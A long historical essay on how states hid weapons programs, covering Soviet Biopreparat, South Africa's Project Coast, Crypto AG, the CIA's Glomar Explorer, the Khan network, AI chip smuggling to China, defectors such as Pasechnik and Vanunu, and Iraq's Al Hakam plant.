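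Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly blamed the military in May 1992 for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. He had been the Communist Party chief there at the time and said that the KGB had later admitted the cause to him. The Russian defence ministry went back to denying military responsibility. In 1998 one of its generals said that his computer analysis had favoured sabotage meant to discredit the military institute in the city.

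### Why the outbreak did not expose Biopreparat

The Sverdlovsk evidence pointed to a military site that American analysts already suspected. They could learn little from it about Biopreparat, a separate network of institutes and drug factories in other cities, because the victims' location, the roadblocks and the minister's visit would have been the same if Biopreparat had never existed.

The two governments also spent more than a decade arguing about what had happened. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and the BWC had no inspectors. Even if the Soviet Union had admitted a leak, that would not have settled whether it had broken the treaty, which depended partly on how much anthrax it held. Meselson estimated that less than a gram was released, an amount that defensive research could have explained. In 1986 the DIA estimated up to 10 kilograms, and American weapons veterans ridiculed Meselson's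 figure.

The accident probably made Biopreparat more important. The government closed the production plant at Sverdlovsk and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, one of Biopreparat's sites. Yeltsin said he had believed the production facilities were being scrapped and later found out that they had been moved. The replacement plant operated under civilian cover while Western analysts were still trying to prove what the old one had done. Stepnogorsk had an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, but American officials did not learn its full extent until after Kazakhstan became independent.

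### What Western governments knew before 1989

Leitenberg and Zilinskas, as quoted by FAS, judge American intelligence on the program "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s and only slightly better for the 1980s. Some of the estimates were right, however. In 1986 the DIA published a report concluding that the Soviet effort was too large to have a peaceful explanation and was quickly adopting new biotechnology. Outsiders chiefly lacked an account of the organization that linked the civilian institutes to the military. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, provided one after he defected to Britain in October 1989.

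The Reagan administration had weakened its case by also accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of using a fungal poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, later found that charge unsubstantiated. Scientists who doubted the yellow rain evidence had some reason to distrust the same agencies about Sverdlovsk. The National Security Archive observes that, in retrospect, the American allegations understated the Soviet program.

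Alibek recalls that a car with American diplomatic plates once parked opposite the Moscow headquarters. Several people got out, looked at the fence for a few moments and drove away. His colleagues talked about it for days. He does not say whether the visitors knew what the building was.

### What only the military knew

Most of what historians know about Biopreparat comes from its scientists and managers, who could describe their own institutes but did not see the most important decisions. The General Staff decided what the weapons were for. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked their interviewees how the Soviet Union planned to use the weapons, they got educated guesses based on conversations with military colleagues. Many interviewees thought the target was China.

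Alibek's memoir is much better evidence on the organization and its cover than on military plans. He describes a meeting in 1988 at which officers discussed putting biological agents on SS-18 intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that nobody ever completed or tested such a system. The officers may well have discussed it, but Alibek, who attended as a manager, could not tell how far the plan would go.

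The military archives remain closed, and Russian law punishes people who reveal details of the old program. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia's official position has been that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. In 2016 Zilinskas wrote that the three Defense Ministry institutes were as secret as they had been in Soviet times and probably still held the microbes developed as weapons. He feared that they could become the basis of a new program. He and Leitenberg had written earlier that, because outsiders did not know what the institutes had done since 1992, "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared".

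## Private companies as cover for state programs, from the 1950s on

The Soviet government owned every factory and institute in Biopreparat, so it could put weapons work in any of them. In a market economy, a government has to involve private companies. It can set up a new firm, much as the German navy and its shipbuilders did in The Hague. It can also secretly buy an existing one, use a businessman's name as cover, or rely on independent traders to buy what it cannot openly order. Between them, South Africa, two Western intelligence agencies and the customers of a Pakistani engineer tried all of these methods.

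### South Africa's private laboratories

South Africa's defence minister approved a chemical and biological weapons program, Project Coast, in 1981, six years after the country ratified the Biological Weapons Convention. Wouter Basson, a young military doctor, ran it. The military first sent him abroad to learn how other countries organized such work. Gould and Folb (2000), in *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program*, write that he reported that civilian front companies in other countries did the offensive research, up to the point of making weapons. He was wrong about the West, where the armed forces did this work themselves, but South Africa copied the arrangement he described.

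South Africa's chemical and biological weapons program had two laboratories, both founded in 1982. Delta G Scientific did the chemical work and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories (RRL) did the biological work. A third company, Infladel, passed them money from a secret defence fund. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) explains that private firms could buy equipment more easily under sanctions, pay scientists more than the army did and let them stay in touch with foreign colleagues. On paper, RRL's directors owned the company in equal shares, but when they received their share certificates they had to sign blank, undated forms transferring the shares to someone else.

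RRL presented itself as a contract laboratory for medical, farming and veterinary research. About 15 percent of its projects were private work, and its scientists published some of their results. One director recalled that commercial work grew from 5 to about 30 percent of projects but never used more than a tenth of the budget. Delta G made a herbicide for sugar cane growers. Most of the remaining effort went into riot-control agents, which Delta G produced by the ton, and poisons that RRL's scientists expected the security forces to use for assassinations.

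Neither company could have survived on its civilian customers. RRL did not adopt Good Laboratory Practice, the quality rules that drug regulators expect of a testing laboratory, until just before the military sold the company in 1991. A firm that depended on outside contracts would probably have done so years earlier. The delay was a better sign of a cover company than the security at the gate, though an outsider would have had to know the contract research business to notice it.

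Delta G had 165 employees in 1987, about 20 of them scientists, and RRL had roughly 30 to 40 scientists and technicians. They all signed secrecy agreements, but what they knew varied a lot. Delta G's staff stripped the labels from raw materials on arrival, and the production manager received process instructions that did not name the product. One drug had a code name that suggested a refinery catalyst, in case the plant operators asked about it. Lucia Steenkamp, who did doctoral research related to AIDS at Delta G, thought Basson was a client. Yet the purpose of both laboratories was "an open secret" among Afrikaans-speaking scientists, so some employees may have known less about it than scientists outside the companies did.

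The military sold both companies to their managers and staff in 1991. The chief of the defence force had warned that a buyer from the chemical industry would be able to work out what Delta G had been doing. By 1994 RRL was in voluntary liquidation because it could not find enough commercial work to replace the military contracts.

Journalists had by then reported that the program existed, and in April 1994 the American and British ambassadors raised it with President F.W. de Klerk. Most of the detail came out because of an unrelated arrest in January 1997, when the narcotics police detained Basson on suspicion of selling ecstasy. Investigators then found four trunks of project documents at the home of one of his associates. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, questioned the scientists in public in 1998. A judge acquitted Basson of every charge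 in 2002, including the drug charges, and accepted that he had believed the documents were destroyed. In 2000, South Africa still left RRL's weapons work out of its declarations under the convention, two years after the laboratory's scientists had described it publicly.

### A Swiss company with secret owners

Crypto AG was a real business. Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, founded it in Switzerland, where it began operating in 1952 and became one of the leading makers of encryption machines. Its main customers were governments. More than 120 countries bought its equipment, according to DW, and SecureWorld lists Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican among them.

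Hagelin already had an informal understanding with American codebreakers when the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates their 50–50 ownership from 12 June 1970. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped them hide it. The two agencies then had the machines rigged so they could read customers' messages.

Only a few people at Crypto AG knew who owned it. The rest of the staff designed, built and sold the machines in good faith, although some engineers became suspicious when managers stopped them from fixing weaknesses. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the salesmen, Hans Bühler, who did not know the secret, and held him for nine months. The company paid about $1 million for his release and then dismissed him, and he told journalists about his suspicions. The BND, worried about exposure, sold its half to the CIA, which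 became the sole owner on 30 June 1994.

In February 2020 the German broadcaster ZDF, the *Washington Post* and Swiss television used a leaked classified CIA history to reveal the company's ownership. The security specialist Schneier (2020) commented in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that "this isn't really news", since people had long known that the company weakened its machines for the Americans. The documents added proof and detail. The ownership had stayed secret for almost 50 years. For about half that time people had increasingly suspected the rigging, but many customers kept buying the machines.

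Crypto AG dissolved in 2019, after a new firm took over its products and some of its staff. According to Crypto Museum, the new firm dismissed all its employees in July 2020 after action by the Swiss government. Many had probably never known about the operation.

### Howard Hughes and the mining ship

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, more than three miles deep. The CIA wanted to raise it, which meant keeping an enormous ship over one spot for weeks without telling anyone why. The planners chose deep-sea mining as the cover because the industry was "in its infancy, potentially quite profitable", according to a 1974 memorandum to Henry Kissinger quoted by Gizmodo. Few people knew what a mining ship should look like or how long it should stay in one place.

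According to Bennett (2024), in *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release*, Howard Hughes agreed in November 1970 to front a CIA project as a mining venture. Hughes was a billionaire known for secrecy, so people would not expect him to explain an expensive new venture. He owned real companies, but the mining venture never had to sell any ore. The CIA paid for the ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, through intermediaries so nobody could trace the money to the US Treasury. Estimates of the cost range from $350 million to $500 million.

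The CIA kept the file in a special compartment open to a small group in the White House and the intelligence agencies, and to the engineers and contractors who needed to know. The ship reached the site on 4 July 1974. Aid, Burr and Blanton (2010) report in *Project Azorian* that two Soviet naval vessels then watched it almost continuously for nearly 14 days. The mission director had crates stacked on the helicopter deck to stop the Soviets from landing, and the crew prepared to destroy sensitive material. But the observers saw the ship lowering a long string of pipe towards the seabed, as they would have expected a mining ship to do. In August the ship raised part of the submarine, but the rest broke off and sank.

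By then the cover was already in danger. Thieves had broken into a Hughes office in June, and a document connecting Howard Hughes to the CIA and the ship was missing. CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* describes how the agency asked the FBI for help and the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police. The search spread the secret to people who had no reason to keep it, and rumours reached the press that autumn. The *Los Angeles Times* published a first account on 7 February 1975. The CIA's director persuaded other editors to wait, but the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the story on 18 March, ending a cover that had lasted a little over four years. The Soviets sent a ship to guard the wreck, and the White House cancelled a second attempt.

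### The Khan network's traders

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home and led Pakistan's enrichment program, which bought much of its equipment from European firms through purchasing agents. Later he and his associates sold the technology to other countries, including Iran and Libya. From 1997, Libya tried to buy a complete enrichment plant.

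The Libyan order shows how the trading firms worked. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, ran a computer trading company there and handled much of the network's business. In 2001 he arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, to make centrifuge parts. Scomi belonged to a group that served the oil and gas industry. It said it thought the parts were for that industry too, and Malaysian police accepted this. The contract was worth about $3.4 million, and the parts went to another trading company in Dubai, which concealed the real customer.

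These firms were privately owned, so most of them were not front companies in the strict sense. The final buyer was a state, whose role was hidden. The organizers knew what they were selling, but a supplier that saw only a single order for precision metal parts might not have known. It is unclear how much Pakistan's leaders knew about the sales abroad. Khan took sole responsibility on television in February 2004 and later withdrew that account.

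Pakistan's own purchases had attracted attention in Europe by the late 1970s. The sales to Libya stayed out of public view for about six years, but American and British intelligence knew of them through informants in the network. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked at the Malaysian factory, later said he was one of those informants. In October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya, was diverted to Italy at the request of the American and British governments, and inspectors removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Libya announced in December that it was giving up its weapons programs.

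### How much business the cover required

| | Owner | Ordinary business | Who knew | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Project Coast** | The military, behind nominal shareholders | Some contract research and a herbicide | Many scientists knew the general purpose; Basson knew the most | A drug arrest and trunks of documents, after about 15 years |
| **Crypto AG** | CIA and BND, later the CIA alone | Cipher machines for over 120 countries | A few people at the company | A leaked CIA history, after almost 50 years |
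| **Hughes mining ship** | The CIA, behind Hughes | None | Cleared officials, contractors and crew | A burglary and the press, after just over 4 years |
| **Khan's sales to Libya** | Private traders | Computer trading and engineering | The organizers and some suppliers | Informants and a ship search, after about 6 years |

How much real business a cover company did depended mostly on whom its owner had to convince. Hughes's ship had to convince observers at a distance, and Soviet sailors could not inspect the mining company's accounts. RRL dealt with suppliers and new recruits at close range, so it needed some genuine research, but nobody checked whether that research covered its expenses. Crypto AG had to satisfy the governments it was spying on, and its sales were the operation itself, because the CIA and the BND would have had nothing to read if those governments had stopped buying. Khan's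 network had to convince a supplier only that a single order was legitimate.

Crypto AG was the most commercial of these firms and kept its secret the longest. Real business probably helps protect a secret, because customers and staff who find nothing odd have no reason to ask questions. These four cases cannot establish that, however, because the mining cover story only had to last for a few summers and the comparison leaves out companies that nobody has exposed.

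The secrets of all four came out through documents and informants, not through anyone showing that the business made no sense. People could have found that RRL was short of paying customers and that the mining company had no plan for ore sales that could justify such a ship. That nobody exposed them this way may only mean that few people were looking at the accounts. Private companies have ordinary reasons to keep their finances confidential, and investors often lose money on new industries.

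### AI chips and hidden buyers

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have used many of the same methods as Khan's traders. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two likely routes. Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in other countries and ship them on. For larger orders, smugglers set up real cloud computing firms that buy directly from the manufacturers, keep some of the chips and re-export the rest. A working data centre gives such a firm a good reason to order thousands of chips. Some sellers have simply labelled their shipments as tea or toys.

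In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* how many chips had got through, working from both the supply and demand sides of the trade. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, a unit of AI computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.

To estimate smuggling from the export side, its researchers added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They reduced this to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected. They based that assumption partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If only 10 percent of smuggling is detected, the total is eight times as large as if 80 percent is.

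From the Chinese side, the estimate builds on the earlier CNAS model by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer.

| Estimate, through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
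| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI gave more weight to the export side, but the result is closer to the higher estimate because both estimates have a long tail of very large values that pulls the average up. Averaging also narrows the range, though some of that extra precision may be illusory because a few of the same cases appear on both sides. The totals leave out chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet, a practice that was generally legal.

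Two cases account for about nine tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company, which then sent most of them to China. The prosecutors noted that this company couldn't store or use so many servers. In the other, reporters compared what Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had bought with what it had installed. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This material balance leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, but it does not show where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

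Much of the demand is commercial. Reselling the chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them online. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. Chinese start-ups have told reporters that restricted chips are easy to get. They want them because American chips are faster and have better software than the Chinese alternatives. A military laboratory could buy from the same dealers and look like any other customer.

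A hidden buyer is much weaker evidence of a state program in the AI chip market than it was in Khan's. Very few people want centrifuge parts for an innocent purpose, so a false customer name on an order for them strongly suggested a weapons program. The export rules on AI chips, however, gave almost every ambitious Chinese company a motive to hide its name.

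## Defectors and insiders who exposed hidden programs, 1986–1995

Between 1986 and 1995, five people left secret weapons programs in four countries and told foreigners what they knew. Their posts ranged from technician to government minister. Foreign intelligence agencies already suspected all four countries, so the insiders mainly supplied verifiable details.

### Mordechai Vanunu's photographs

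Vanunu worked as a technician at Dimona from 1976 until he lost his job in 1985. Though junior, he worked in the underground separation plant that American visitors had failed to find in the 1960s, and he knew its layout and roughly how much plutonium it produced. Before he left, he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs, which he later offered to the *Sunday Times* in London.

The *Sunday Times* had embarrassed itself in 1983 by buying forged Hitler diaries, so it checked Vanunu's account carefully. The physicist Frank Barnaby, who had worked on British nuclear weapons, questioned him at length, and the American bomb designer Theodore Taylor examined the evidence. On 30 September 1986, Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome, seized him and shipped him to Israel. The newspaper published the story on 5 October. An Israeli court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason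 and espionage, which suggests he had not made the story up.

American intelligence had concluded by 1974 that Israel had nuclear weapons, and Washington kept to its 1969 understanding with Israel. Norway asked to inspect the heavy water it had sold to Israel, as it had a right to do. Israel refused, but eventually agreed to sell about half of it back.

Vanunu had worked in the plant for years, and his description of it has held up well. He had never counted the weapons, however, and the newspaper's estimate of 100 to 200 has not held up. It relied on production figures that implied a much more powerful reactor than most analysts think Dimona had. Common estimates are now around 90.

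### Chang Hsien-yi and Taiwan's research institute

Chang was an army colonel and deputy director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, a nominally civilian body. It did ordinary nuclear research and ran a Canadian reactor of the same type as India's CIRUS. The United States had made Taiwan stop weapons-related work there in the 1970s, but some of it resumed. Chang's post let him see most of the institute's projects and its dealings with the military.

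The CIA had recruited Chang several years before he left, so it could compare his reports with other intelligence over time. In January 1988 it brought him and his family to the United States. Chang has said that he took no documents because the Americans already had plenty of evidence and wanted a witness who could confirm it. American officials then demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor and end the work, and Taiwan agreed. General Hau Pei-tsun, then chief of the general staff, later described the demands in his published diary.

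Taiwan relied on the United States for its security and its reactor fuel, so it could hardly refuse. Chang's evidence was weaker on the government's intentions. As a deputy director, he could describe the research but could not establish whether the president had ever decided to build a bomb. Taiwanese officials have said that the government wanted only the ability to build one, which would make the program a case of hedging.

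### Vladimir Pasechnik walks into an embassy

In the mid-1970s the Soviet defence ministry offered Pasechnik, a biophysicist in Leningrad, his own institute. According to his *Guardian* obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), he had an unlimited budget and recruited 400 scientists, supposedly to help Soviet biology catch up with the West. His Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations officially developed vaccines and ways to protect crops.

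Pasechnik explained to Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, that he worked out the institute's purpose from top-secret documents he received as director. Nobody had told him directly. By the mid-1980s his staff were working intensively on plague. He knew his own institute in detail and a good deal about Biopreparat's other main institutes, but he says he learned only after defecting that the work broke a treaty.

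In October 1989, while visiting France, Pasechnik went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British intelligence checked his identity, flew him to England within hours and questioned him in a safe house over several years, according to Zilinskas. Urban, however, had earlier written that Pasechnik defected on a business trip to Britain. Pasechnik told Urban that he defected out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to help stop it.

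Christopher Davis, a doctor on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, was among those who questioned him. In *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for the American public television series Frontline, he recalled that his heart sank at the first message about the defector. The message described part of the program as strategic, meaning that the weapons could decide a whole war by attacking an enemy's population. British analysts were already convinced that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret program. They knew "quite a lot of the bones", Davis said, but lacked detail about the weapons and had faced years of scepticism.

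British officials at first treated Pasechnik's information with caution because they knew little about him. They compared it with satellite images and earlier intelligence. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected the Soviet sites, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the American and British governments had collected an impressive amount of intelligence by the mid-1980s. But it took a credible witness to interest the president and the prime minister.

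The public did not learn Pasechnik's name for more than three years, until Urban named and interviewed him in the *Spectator* on 23 January 1993, though Zilinskas dates the disclosure to 1994. London and Washington had kept the matter private because they hoped to settle it with Moscow.

### Pressure on Gorbachev

Soviet officials realized that Pasechnik could reveal many of their secrets, and argued about what to admit. Hoffman (2010) published the documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every earlier claim that the country had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the idea the next day.

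On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memo about the program, though Hoffman considers it very selective. On 17 May the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the subject with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who said he didn't think it could be true but would check. In late July officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's answer, which included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

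According to slides on the Soviet program from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Alibek brought Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, the written reply to the May protest. Karpov told him that he knew what Alibek did for a living and that nothing in the reply was true.

In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress, Leitenberg (2014) says that American and British leaders and officials raised the program with Gorbachev or Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. He says Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew about the program while he was denying it. The Politburo had discussed destroying the weapons stockpile but keeping the rest of the program as early as November 1986.

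Gorbachev was also losing control of eastern Europe and facing food shortages at home, and the Western governments did not want to weaken him. Their discretion may have made it easier for him to invite inspectors, but it also let him keep denying the program without public consequences.

### Four institutes in January 1991

The two sides spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the size of the team and even its members' vaccinations. This gave the Soviet institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 a joint American and British team, including Kelly and Davis, spent two weeks visiting four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had described in detail.

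At the immunology institute near Chekhov, south of Moscow, the staff wore civilian clothes, but Davis remembered seeing guns on a guardroom wall. The other three institutes were harder to reconcile with civilian work.

| Institute | What the inspectors found | What the hosts said |
|---|---|---|
| **Obolensk** (bacteria) | A heavy steel test chamber with a badly dented inner door | Workmen had used a hammer to make the door fit |
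| **Koltsovo** (viruses) | Signs of smallpox research and a chamber for testing airborne viruses | Technical staff admitted the smallpox work, then senior officials denied it |
| **Leningrad** (Pasechnik's own institute) | Chambers built for explosive tests, and enclosed milling machines | The chambers were for farm projects and the machines ground salt |

The chamber at Obolensk was dark, and the hosts said the light did not work. When a colleague handed Davis a small torch, a Soviet official grabbed it and refused to let go for several minutes. Davis thought the man had mistaken it for a secret sampling device. The hosts also closed the plague laboratories, claiming they were under quarantine.

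When Davis asked about smallpox at Koltsovo, the tour stopped for about an hour while the staff made telephone calls. The World Health Organization had allowed the Soviet Union to keep smallpox in Moscow, but not to move it to a secret laboratory in Siberia.

The inspectors could not examine documents, the two sides argued about samples, and the hosts insisted on taking any photographs themselves. Kelly writes that the visits confirmed Western intelligence but produced no "smoking gun". A country may legally use a test chamber to develop masks and detectors, and when a civilian explanation failed, the hosts called the work defensive. A milling machine for salt in an institute with blast chambers is very odd, but it does not by itself prove that the institute was making weapons.

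The team was also looking for what Pasechnik had told it to expect. An inspector who had never heard of him would probably have noticed the strange equipment and the evasive answers, but would have found it much harder to rule out secret defensive research. The visits were therefore a better test of his description of the buildings than of his account of their purpose. Kelly warns more generally that other intelligence may influence what inspectors think they have seen.

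### Yeltsin admits the program

Boris Yeltsin, who replaced Gorbachev at the end of 1991, was at first more open about the weapons program. In early 1992 he told British officials that it had continued and that he wanted to dismiss its leaders. Leitenberg says the United States then forced him to admit this publicly. In April he issued a decree ending the program.

The officials who had run the program kept their jobs, however, and new defectors reported that the work was continuing. In August the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and his American counterpart, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote to the Russian foreign minister that parts of the program seemed to be going on without Yeltsin's knowledge, according to the letter, which Urban obtained. In September the three governments signed a joint statement in which Russia agreed to further visits.

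Yeltsin also ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. Kelly writes that the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong. When Urban visited that December, Pasechnik's successor told him the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe the successor.

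In 1993 and 1994 Western teams visited four facilities, including Obolensk for a second time. At the convertible factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk and a veterinary institute at Pokrov, they found evidence of weapons-related activity since 1975, such as hardened production buildings and space for filling weapons. But Russia defined each site by its legal boundaries, so the teams could not freely explore neighbouring buildings that belonged to other organizations.

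Russia had also insisted on visiting Western sites in return for the inspections meant to expose its weapons program, which was disguised as civilian work. In February 1994 its inspectors went to two facilities of the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The industry reacted angrily, and its opposition to inspections contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

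The talks ended in 1996 without any visits to the Russian military's biological institutes. Davis (2014), in *The Elephant in the Room*, told Congress that Russia had never admitted the program's real size, although many people believed the problem had been solved in the 1990s.

### Ken Alibek's wider view

Alibek fled to the United States with his family in late 1992. He had been Biopreparat's first deputy director, and Kelly considered his overview better than Pasechnik's. He had also taken part in the inspections on the Soviet side, and he confirmed that the hosts had deceived the inspectors.

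Alibek arrived three years after Pasechnik, so American officials could compare the two men's accounts with each other and with the inspectors' reports. The accounts agreed on the main points. Alibek's information also helped Western officials plan the 1993 and 1994 visits, which were a stronger test than the 1991 visits because he knew what the hosts had been trying to hide.

The weakest part of his account concerns the biological warhead for SS-18 missiles, which was never completed. According to CISSM's slides, it did not come up in his debriefings, and the work dated to the 1970s, whereas his memoir presents the idea as new in 1988. Even Davis spoke in the Frontline interview as though the Soviet Union had mastered such missiles.

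Alibek was chief scientist at Hadron, an American company, when he advised Congress on defence against biological attack in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999). That position gave him some reason to emphasize the threat, so his later public claims deserve more caution than his answers in the first debriefings.

### Hussein Kamel and the documents

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's military industries, including its secret weapons programs. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 after a family quarrel. UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for disarming Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, questioned him there later that month.

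UNSCOM had already caught Iraq lying about biological weapons. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM reviewed the program in autumn 1994, including Iraq's purchases of growth media for microbes, and confronted the Iraqi government in February 1995. In July, a month before Kamel left, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

His departure mattered most because of how Baghdad reacted. The Iraqi government, which seems to have feared what he would say, handed over a large collection of documents that it said he had hidden on his farm. UNSCOM's report, circulated with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), says the papers and later admissions showed Iraq had "very substantially misled" the inspectors for four years. UNSCOM had to revise earlier favourable findings,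 most of which it had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. It also thought Iraq had released only selected kinds of documents.

Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. They could not verify this, partly because Iraq had destroyed many weapons secretly and kept poor records of it. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after promises of a pardon and was dead within days. American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that he had been largely right.

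### How far to trust an insider

Insiders are most reliable about the rooms they worked in and the people they managed, and less reliable about plans they heard of from others. For example, two Biopreparat managers who agreed about the military's intentions may only have heard the same rumours.

Other people can also exaggerate an insider's story. Pasechnik told Urban that Soviet scientists had not succeeded in making antibiotic-resistant plague by the time he left in 1989. Wright's obituary of Pasechnik nevertheless says that the Soviet Union could produce "super plagues" in large quantities by 1987. According to the CISSM slides, scientists had tested genetically modified agents and had them ready by 1990, but the military had stockpiled only unmodified ones.

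An insider may invent the whole story, as the Iraqi refugee code-named "Curveball" did a few years after Kamel left. A believable manner and technical knowledge are not enough to confirm an account. Those of Vanunu, Pasechnik and Alibek each had independent support, such as an outside expert's review or another defector's evidence. The government's reaction can also help, but it can mislead, because a state may hide lawful military research or punish someone for revealing a harmless secret.

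Governments cannot rely on an insider arriving when they need one. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik left. Vanunu came forward after losing his job, and Kamel after falling out with his relatives. Chang was the exception, since the CIA had cultivated him and could help choose when he left. Timing also affects what a government can do with an insider's information. Kelly thinks the Soviet inspections would have been inconceivable before Gorbachev's final years in power.

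### The programs nobody has exposed

Historians can study only the hidden programs that someone has found, so they cannot calculate how often concealment works. If outsiders have exposed 10 programs, the total may be 10, for a detection rate of 100 percent, or 100, for a rate of 10 percent. The exposed cases would look the same either way. Studying more of these cases would improve the history of how programs come to light, but it would not reveal how many remain hidden.

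Estimates of how long secrets last have the same gap, and they also leave out programs that a government closed before anyone noticed.

Captured or opened archives can partly correct for this, because they can record secret projects whether or not foreigners found them. The German naval records document such projects from the 1920s. South Africa's 1993 announcement that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons did not depend on a defector either. But states that lose wars or change their political systems are not typical, and they may have destroyed their most sensitive files first.

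Foreign intelligence agencies suspected all four countries before the five insiders spoke. This might mean agencies usually notice a large program, even if they misunderstand it. It might also mean they listen more readily to people who confirm an existing suspicion. An insider from a program that nobody suspected would have been harder to believe, and might have left no trace in the public record.

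## Iraq's Al Hakam plant and the test of declared purpose, 1991–1997

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq had biological weapons, but they did not know about its main production plant, Al Hakam, in the desert about 60 kilometres from Baghdad. Coalition aircraft never bombed it. After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Iraq told the UN about Al Hakam in May 1991, describing it as a plant that would later make vaccines or protein. The UN inspectors of UNSCOM took four years to show that this was a cover story.

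### A weapons plant that became a feed factory

Iraq built Al Hakam between March and December 1988 to produce biological agents for weapons. Foreign companies had helped build its earlier chemical weapons complex, and their presence helped expose that site's purpose. No foreign company worked on Al Hakam, according to *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, a summary by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999. Much of the buying went through an import office that officially belonged to the Ministry of Trade. A 1986 order, quoted in UNMOVIC's longer history, the *Compendium*, made this office "the civilian cover" for the Technical Research Centre, the security body that took over the biological program in 1987.

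Iraq adopted the animal feed story only after the war ended in early 1991, when its leaders decided to hide the biological program. In April they told the UN that Iraq had no biological weapons. That summer they had the weapons destroyed and the documents removed, and staff cleaned the sites. By the time inspectors first reached Al Hakam, in September 1991, it was a civilian plant trying to produce protein from yeast for animal feed. It later added a pesticide made from insect-killing bacteria. The inspectors' samples tested negative for weapons agents.

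Al Hakam differed from Biopreparat's institutes, where weapons work continued behind the civilian work. UN inspectors never found evidence that Iraq resumed making biological weapons after 1991. The feed and pesticide production hid what the plant had done before and gave Iraq a reason to keep its equipment and trained staff. Several people later told the American-led Iraq Survey Group the same about the pesticide production, according to its *Final Report*. UNMOVIC thought Iraq might have meant to make civilian products at Al Hakam until it wanted weapons again.

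### What did not fit

The first inspectors noticed anti-aircraft units around the perimeter and buildings that resembled bunkers. The plant's three areas were spread over a site of 3 by 6 kilometres, far more room than a feed factory needs. Iraq later described it as one of the largest plants of its kind in the world, but could not produce any public announcement about it from the time of construction. The desert location was also inconvenient, because trucks had to bring in the water and the brewery waste that the plant used as raw material.

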